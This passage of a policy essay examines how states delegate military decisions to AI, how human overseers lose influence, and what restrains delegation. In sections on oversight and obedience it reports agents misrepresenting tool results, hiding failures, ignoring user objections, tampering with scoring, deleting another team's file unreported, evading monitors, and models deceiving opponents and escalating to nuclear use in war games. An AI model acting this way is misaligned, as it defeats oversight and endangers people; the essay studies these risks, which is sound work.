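The Israeli army disputes this account. According to Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, it denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its strikes followed the rules on proportionality and precautions. Both sides agree that the system exists, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully officers checked its output. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests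 that checks lasting under a minute would probably reflect pressure to approve many targets, fatigue, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

If the officers are right, the army delegated something close to the choice of whom to kill, though people still set the rules for strikes. The officers said commanders had allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill as many as 15 or 20 bystanders.

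The state-conflict argument doesn't explain this case well. Hamas had no comparable AI, and Israel was not about to lose to an enemy that decided faster. Israeli intelligence seems to have wanted more targets than its staff could produce. In a 2021 book, an officer whom +972 identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. As the competence argument would predict, an army can want to remove that bottleneck even when no rival forces it to.

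### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, supported almost all the American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status (*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, 2026).

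Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for hitting them. According to Defense Department data cited in the article, Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that people made the final decision on what to strike and when. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers had an "exceedingly small" window for this decision, but gave no figure.

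The number of strikes is a poor measure of how much judgement people gave up. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but human review may still have been possible, because teams can work in parallel and planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war. Accounts also differ on how many of the targets Maven supplied. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

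On that first day a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier put it at 168 or more. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its compound. US targeting data still listed it as military. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

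The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and people familiar with the case disagree about AI's part in it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who blame human analysts. They say the base was probably on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would normally have rechecked it 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A later Bloomberg report, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also blames compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. AI did not independently decide to attack a school in either account.

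Both accounts suggest that human approval gave little protection here because the reviewers relied on the same outdated information as the software. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check other sources. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

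The military responded to Minab by using more AI. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir also upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. These changes may well prevent some mistakes, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, which a program could search for every target. But a failure of human review has also led to more automation. Each mistake that AI could have caught becomes a reason to rely on it more, and this can continue for a long time without anyone deciding to remove people.

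Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. If the military doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted strikes, it can't tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

AI clearly helped the United States strike more targets in the war, but it does not seem to have improved the chance of winning much. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. President Trump and his advisers still made the decisions about the war's aims and when to stop.

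### What the Pentagon permits

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Directive 3000.09, which Scharre's team wrote in 2012 and the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and before deployment, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

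In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts that its aims included giving the department's three million civilian and military staff advanced AI tools. Hegseth wrote in the strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. That amounts to claiming that (q − p)L is greater than rC, without estimating either side.

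On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027 and will ask Congress for the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop autonomous systems quickly. Military Times reports that the department will test these systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Hegseth complained that the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly, and his plans are mostly about buying, testing and fielding them faster. They will put many more autonomous weapons into service without settling who approves a strike.

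The Pentagon's most public dispute over human approval has been with Anthropic, one of its own suppliers. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company, as Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a February 2026 statement that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want weapons that operated without human involvement, but insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes. American policy permits some weapons that select their own targets, so if it had agreed, Anthropic would have had to trust the Pentagon's stated intentions.

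Claude nevertheless helped select targets in Iran, because Anthropic objected to removing people from the decision, not to military use as such. A single company may achieve little by refusing. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made their own arrangements with the Pentagon in May.

There is much less evidence about China, which has not fought a major war since 1979. In 2025 Reuters examined Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found military interest in drone swarms and AI planning tools. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their system, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This evidence shows what Chinese researchers want to build, but not which decisions commanders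 have handed over to AI. American planners can't see that either, and if they assume China has handed over more than it has, they may hand over more of their own decisions in response.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military began preparing an operation against a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. According to the report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

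Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays an account of the incident from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

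All the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding.

Nobody had delegated any authority to AI in the case of the Chinese ship. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish two ways AI could influence the decision to go to war. An automated defence might start a war by itself, for example by responding to a cyberattack. Or AI might supply predictions and recommendations to leaders who still make the decision. Erskine and Miller consider more direct AI contributions to these decisions "imminent and inevitable". The ship case fits the second way, except that the AI's output went to an analyst far below the leaders who could have taken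 the country to war. Those leaders would have been acting on the AI's conclusion without knowing it.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their information came from. AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source. The Indian Express adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for using AI, and that some officials feel its rapid adoption is pushing analysts to produce reports faster.

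The case is also a reason for a government not to delegate the next step. The officials who stopped the operation had time to reread the report, and boarding the ship a few hours later would have done little harm. An automated system with authority to act on such reports might have sent the boarding party. Or it might have checked the cargo more carefully than the analyst did, but nobody could have relied on that.

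### Nuclear decisions in simulated crises

The Soviet Union considered a system that would retaliate automatically if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. It built a version called Perimeter, in which a small crew in a bunker would still have made the final decision, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. There is no public sign that any nuclear state has given AI the decision to use them, so the evidence on how AI would make that decision comes from war games.

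*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, reported an early experiment on five language models. Each model played all eight countries in an imaginary world over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. No sensible government would put it in charge of decisions, and all five models are long out of date.

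In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, so a model could deceive its opponent. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on or near the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

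Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the models may well have responded to them as games rather than as real crises. The 95 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national-security experts with older models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they varied significantly with changes to the scenario.

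For a government deciding whether to delegate, these experiments are mainly evidence about r. If a small change in the scenario or the deadline can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, a few successful tests can't show that the model is safe to put in command. Newer models may behave more consistently, and a government could train one to be more cautious. It would then have to decide how cautious, because an enemy might be more willing to challenge a model that never escalated.

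Practice up to December 2026 therefore supports premise 2 for some individual strikes, but hardly at all for campaigns, going to war or nuclear use. Even for strikes, fear of destruction is often not the motive. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, but Russia, which fielded the drone with no link to an operator, does not face destruction by Ukraine. The United States used AI targeting on its largest scale against a much weaker enemy, and so did Israel if the officers' account is right. These states wanted more targets, fewer operators and weapons that jamming couldn't stop, and would probably have wanted them even without a rival that could destroy them. But no two great powers have fought each other with this technology, and the state-conflict argument implies that delegation would be greatest in such a war.

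## How human overseers become ceremonial

A bill passed by the British Parliament does not become law until the monarch assents. The monarch could legally refuse, but none has since Queen Anne in 1708. According to Premise 3 of the state-conflict argument, the people who oversee AI will likewise keep their formal authority but stop affecting the AI's decisions.

The comparison with monarchs is imperfect. They stopped refusing bills because elected ministers had a better claim to decide, whereas an officer who approves an AI's targets has a better claim than the AI and loses influence for practical reasons.

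An overseer can approve everything without being ceremonial. A monarch who approves every bill still has influence if ministers drop the bills they expect the monarch to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so most of the approvals are probably right.

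A better test is to give reviewers some requests they should refuse. In one such test by Anthropic, reported by the software blog Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or about 14 percent. They stopped roughly 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic was explaining why it had made automated review the default, so it had a commercial reason to look for weaknesses in human review. Even so, the testers lost most of their initial influence over the course of a session.

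### Too many decisions and too little time

If n reviewers each need t hours per case, they can review n/t cases an hour. When λ cases arrive every hour, the share they can review is at most

n/(λt)

Ten reviewers who take five minutes per case can review 120 cases an hour. If 600 arrive each hour, they can review only 20 percent, and the other 480 must wait, go ahead without review or be dropped. An army that delays or drops those cases gives up much of what it wanted from the AI. To review every case, it needs 50 reviewers, or the original ten must spend only one minute on each. Israeli officers who checked targets generated by the AI system Lavender described spending even less time, 20 seconds per target.

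Reviewers can keep some influence over the system as a whole by sampling, even if no human judges most of the cases. If they choose 120 cases at random and study them properly, they can estimate how often the AI is wrong and ask for it to be changed or switched off.

More staff cannot help when each decision has to be made within seconds. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, discusses C-RAM, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A person can authorise each engagement, but a former operator says this person just presses a button, and the time available is close to the limit of human reactions. The operator is formally in the loop but can contribute almost nothing to the decision.

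Civilian software has the same problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, found agents that completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. In 25 of the 42 incidents where human intervention failed with less autonomous agents, the agent continued or escalated despite the user's objections. A collection of failures cannot show how often people succeed in stopping an agent, but it does show that being able to object does not guarantee that the agent will stop.

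### Reviewing an AI with its own information

An overseer with plenty of time still needs something to check the AI's answer against. Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, say in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that AI tools for intelligence work already narrow the options officers see before any human review begins. An officer who receives three plans from an AI can reject all of them, but cannot choose a fourth that the software discarded without mentioning it.

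The AI's account of its own work may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which agents misrepresented the results of their tools, gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. An overseer who reads only the report will approve the work. The remedy is to consult an independent source, as the officials did too late when they asked where the report on the Chinese ship had come from. But this takes time, which increases t and reduces the number of cases anyone can review.

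Some errors also look like success. An agent made by the software company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in everyone else. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

### How readily people trust the AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the recommendation was attributed to an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time,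 compared with 25 percent for people who knew a little more and 16 percent for those who knew the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer. But some people switched to the correct answer, so switching more often does not necessarily mean making more mistakes.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This time they separated good advice from bad. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Military education may explain the difference, though the study could not prove it.

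Both groups also failed to adopt correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Some people may have trusted their first answer, but people don't always defer to a machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

These results are less reassuring about overseers of very good AI. The experimenters randomized whether each piece of advice was right, so the supposed AI was far less reliable than anything an army would want. Participants also saw only ten cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has watched an AI be right for a year may therefore trust it much more than a cadet did after a few minutes.

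In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six programming tasks with a modern coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden flaws. In 79 percent of the failures, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

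A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a flaw, and an overseer who meets one serious error in a thousand cases would have far less to keep them alert.

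It is unclear how well these findings apply to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. A programmer who will have to maintain the code for years may well read it more carefully than a volunteer in a laboratory, though fatigue over a working week could make the programmer less careful.

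### Fading skill and the fear of blame

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, so that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. They add that developers train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could also reinforce behaviour the overseer should have stopped.

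An overseer's skill seems to matter. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden flaws and beginners fixed 17 percent, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than people who rarely did. This suggests that an overseer needs to know how to do the work, and that experience supervising an agent is a poor substitute. The experiment does not show that anyone's skill faded. Direct evidence of that will take years to collect, because people have not been supervising capable agents for long.

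The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may gradually lose the ability to notice that an important clause is missing. The article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Armies could do this too, since they already spend most of peacetime training. But if a generation of officers had never planned a campaign without AI, somebody would first have to teach them a skill that seemed obsolete.

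An overseer who still has the skill may be afraid to use it. If an officer overrules an AI that is nearly always right and people die, investigators will ask why. If the officer approves and the AI is wrong, the officer can point to the AI's record. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which helps an officer who lets the AI proceed. The effect may reverse when the officer has to order a strike, because refusing is then the inaction.

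People can be blamed even when they go along with a machine. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but DiNapoli reports no known consequences for anyone who developed or deployed it. He borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system fails. An institution that needs someone to hold responsible can therefore have a good reason to keep overseers who change nothing.

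### An overseer with no bias at all

Suppose an overseer has enough time, sees all the evidence, keeps in practice and fears nobody. The AI is right 98 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the human is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The AI's chance of being right when they disagree is

(0.98 × 0.20) / (0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80) ≈ 0.92

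In 1,000 cases, the human overseer and the AI disagree 212 times, and the AI is right in 196 of those disagreements. An overseer who always overrules the AI when they disagree is right in 80 percent of all cases, which is the human's own accuracy, while one who never overrules it is right in 98 percent. A rational overseer who knows these figures and nothing else about the case therefore never overrules the AI, and has no influence on its decisions.

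The AI only has to be slightly more accurate for this to happen. If it were right 81 percent of the time, it would still be right in slightly more than half the disagreements, and the overseer should still defer every time. In this simple model, human influence disappears as soon as the AI becomes more accurate than the person, rather than fading gradually as the AI improves. Training against automation bias would not restore that influence, since a perfectly trained overseer would also defer.

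People do overrule AI, but often when they shouldn't. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled earlier experiments that compared humans, AI and the two together (106 experiments and 370 measured effects, according to MIT Sloan). On average, the combinations did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They had more success at creating content and at tasks where people outperformed the AI.

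An overseer who always deferred to a better AI would have matched its performance, so people must sometimes have made its decisions worse. The case for military delegation left open whether AI does better without a human, and these experiments help answer that. AI often did better alone in them, though most had nothing to do with war. The systems tested are now old, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. A government that knows this can remove the overseers or teach them to defer, and either way the overseers lose their influence.

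### When a veto is still worth having

If humans and AI make different errors, they could catch more of them together, but this helps little unless the overseer can tell when to overrule the AI. Suppose the human is still right 80 percent of the time overall, including every case where the AI is wrong. In 1,000 cases, the human would be right in 20 disagreements and the AI in 200. Because the AI would be right in 91 percent of disagreements, the overseer should still defer to it unless something distinguishes the 20 cases from the 200.

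An officer may sometimes know that the enemy has begun using a new decoy that wasn't in the AI's training data. Suppose this affects 10 cases in 1,000, and the AI is right in five of them while the officer is right in eight. By overruling the AI only in those 10 cases, the officer prevents three of its 20 errors. This influence is real, but it depends on the officer knowing when to overrule the AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' confidence was a poor guide. They were somewhat better at telling when they had been more thorough than usual, and they spent nearly twice as long on the flaws they caught as on those they missed.

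Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false missile alarm in 1983, also had information that the warning system did not use. Even without it, he could have doubted the alarm because such attacks are rare. If a warning system is right 98 percent of the time, whether or not there is an attack, and makes 10,000 checks for every real attack, it will raise about 200 false alarms for each true one. An officer would be rational to distrust its alarms.

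Even a rare veto can matter, because some errors do more harm than others. If striking is the right choice in half of all cases, an overseer in the 98-and-80-percent example should block a disputed strike when a wrong strike is more than about 12 times as bad as a missed one. Counting approvals would not measure that overseer's value.

But an AI can learn how rare attacks are and how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed one. Once the AI accounts for both, the officer needs further information to improve on its decision. The officer also has to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions to catch the wrong one. Petrov had to consider a single alarm from a system he already had reason to doubt. His case is a good argument for keeping a person in nuclear decisions, but weak evidence that a person would overrule a system that had been right for 20 years.

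Other AI systems could help people check an AI's work. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. Suppose a similar system picks out the 30 most doubtful of the 600 cases that arrive each hour. The ten reviewers can then spend 20 minutes on each of those cases instead of one minute. A second AI could also find the evidence against the first AI's answer, giving the overseer something independent to judge.

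This will probably prevent many errors, but that does not necessarily give people more control. People see only the cases that the second AI selects, so they won't see a problem that both AIs miss. If the second AI blocks dangerous actions without asking anyone, users are safer but have less influence than before. Reviewers gain influence only if they can do something in their 20 minutes that the two systems cannot.

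### When control has moved upstream

People can also control a system by deciding in advance what it may do. Programmers seem to take this more seriously than approving single steps. Users of Anthropic's agent approve nearly every individual request, but Hyrax reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes before starting work. Plans are fewer and easier to judge than individual requests. But the agent must then keep to the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers often assume it will without checking.

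Annett and Giordano describe the same movement in military AI. Their model has five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Organises data and makes recommendations | Make the decision directly |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decide, with the AI shaping how they see the choice |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch and intervene |
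| 4. Conditional | Chooses and carries out actions within a set mission | Design and authorise the system beforehand |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Set doctrine and test the system before use |

They argue that human judgement moves into design and policy at the higher levels instead of disappearing, and that the danger comes from weak human engagement more than from autonomy itself. They recommend mandatory human checkpoints when a conflict might escalate, and auditable decision logs. The model helps show where people could still have influence, but it is a proposal, without evidence that people at levels 4 and 5 would have any.

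DiNapoli considers human control of an AI-enabled system meaningful if a person keeps "the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control when they design and test the system, when they operate it, or when they supervise it as a whole. If they exercise less control at one stage, they must exercise more at another. C-RAM can meet this standard even in fully automatic mode, because engineers have already decided which incoming objects count as threats. By this standard, the operator who presses the button may be ceremonial even though the engineers have meaningful control.

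Some critics say that people cannot control AI if they cannot check its decisions themselves. DiNapoli replies that a conductor does not have to play every instrument in the orchestra. This is a fair answer when results are easier to judge than to produce, since a conductor can hear a wrong note and stop the rehearsal. It applies less well to a general who cannot tell whether a campaign plan is good and may have no chance to test it before the fighting starts.

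*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) explains that controlling a system in advance requires designers to know how it behaves and define the situations in which its limits apply. A car's fuel injector works much too fast for anyone to supervise, but it has one narrow job, and engineers can specify its limits completely. If the context changes or a system can act in ways that nobody defined, limits set beforehand may not cover what it does. Control in advance is therefore most plausible for a gun that shoots down mortar shells and least plausible for an AI that runs a war.

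Testing can partly make up for a lack of theory. DiNapoli points out that Kepler understood how planets move long before Newton explained why. But an AI model's behavior, unlike a planet's motion, can change in a crisis. In Kenneth Payne's war games, a deadline made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive, so designers who had tested it only without a deadline would have badly misjudged the system under their control. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise doubts that control during development is enough when a weapon later chooses its targets with little or no human control.

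Supervisors can correct some of these mistakes afterwards. If a few drones in a swarm attack the wrong vehicles, a supervisor who learns of it can change the swarm's instructions before the next mission. This works when news of the error arrives quickly and the damage is limited, but not for a nuclear launch or a drone that has no radio and never returns.

Someone must also be responsible for upstream control. DiNapoli notes that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed software that proposes targets, and he finds no public rules that do. An army could therefore review a missile carefully but leave the choice of targets to a program that no one had examined as carefully.

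Even where control in advance is real, fewer people have it. An officer may lose all influence over strikes while a small group of ministers, generals and engineers decides what the AI may attack. Premise 3 would then be true of the officer but not of the people at the top. For them to become ceremonial too, AI would have to draft the limits, run the tests and summarise the results, and they would have to approve its work without being able to judge it. They have some protection against this because they make far fewer decisions than a targeting officer and can take weeks to seek independent advice. The calculation that makes it rational to defer also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it doesn't cover a minister's decision about what is worth fighting a war for.

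## What could hold states back

In the earlier calculation, a government delegates when (q − p)L > rC, that is, when the harm it avoids by losing fewer wars outweighs the harm it expects from losing control of its AI. A restraint has to change one of these terms or what the rival does. Unreliable AI raises r, the risk of losing control. Bargaining and nuclear retaliation reduce L, the harm a state suffers if its army is slower. An agreement can stop the rival from delegating first if both sides keep it.

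### Rulers want forces that obey

Rulers have little use for an army that ignores orders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that China's leaders want to direct military operations from Beijing, using machines that obey them.

Some current AI agents often break rules. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched publicly on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) gives 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, which had to free up space in shared storage,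 deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Even an agent that cheats on only 0.8 percent of tasks has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if each task is independent. At 4.1 percent, the rate that *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the chance is over 98 percent. But these figures do not measure r, because most cheating on office tasks is very different from losing control of an army. Commanders also already put up with soldiers who cut corners.

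The rate also depends heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time. That was still the lowest rate of any model tested, and the next lowest was 39 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, warns that training can inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors. If so, a falling rate may partly mean that models are hiding their cheating better.

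War would put AI agents under pressure that ordinary tasks lack. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports results from PropensityBench, a test in which agents chose between a safe method that kept failing and a harmful one that worked. The agents, which ran on models that are now old, chose the harmful method 18.6 percent of the time without pressure and 46.9 percent under pressure. OpenAI's o3 chose it 2.2 percent of the time without pressure, 10.5 percent under maximum pressure, and 40.3 percent when the researchers also gave the dangerous tool a harmless name. Newer models may resist pressure better, but a general would want to see them tested under similar conditions before trusting them.

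This restraint weakens as AI becomes more reliable. In the earlier example of two equal states, each should hold back only while r is above 10 percent. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their agents more obedient, which lowers r. A desperate government may stop holding back even before r falls to 10 percent.

However, AI that really obeys is less dangerous to the ruler who uses it, and more likely to concentrate power. Rulers delay delegating to AI while it is unreliable, so by the time they do delegate, they are less likely to lose control in the most direct way, through the AI disobeying them.

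### Why rivals usually settle

Most disputes between states end without a war, although the state-conflict argument treats defeat in war as the consequence of falling behind. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why rational governments should usually prefer to avoid war. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that expect these losses should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

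Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to either state, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 40 and 60. More generally, let w be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as shares of what they are fighting over. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

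w − a and w + b

The range has a width of a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

States that can bargain still have a motive to delegate. If AI raises A's chance of winning to 60 percent, the range moves up to between 50 and 70, and A can demand more without fighting. B therefore has a reason to match A even if neither expects to fight. But B now stands to lose about 10 points in one dispute, whereas in the state-conflict argument it would lose everything. L is much smaller, while the harm from losing control of its AI is as large as before, so a government that can settle its disputes has much less reason to take a large risk with AI.

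### When bargaining fails

Fearon finds two main ways in which rational states can still end up at war. In one, each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to mislead. If Japan's leaders had told Russia how good their forces were before the war of 1904, the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Military AI could make this problem worse. A state whose AI has found a way into its rival's air-defence network cannot prove it without helping the rival fix the weakness.

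The other is a commitment problem: a deal exists that both prefer to war, but at least one side would have a reason to break it later. A large advantage from striking first can cause this. Let f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and s its chance if B does. A deal that neither side wants to break exists only if

f − s < a + b

In the example, the costs add up to 0.2. If fast AI raises A's chance of winning to 0.65 when A attacks first and cuts it to 0.35 when A is attacked, the difference is 0.3. This is more than the costs, so no such deal exists. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often this large. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not think war was better than any deal diplomats could reach. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage narrows the range of possible deals and makes other causes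 of war more dangerous.

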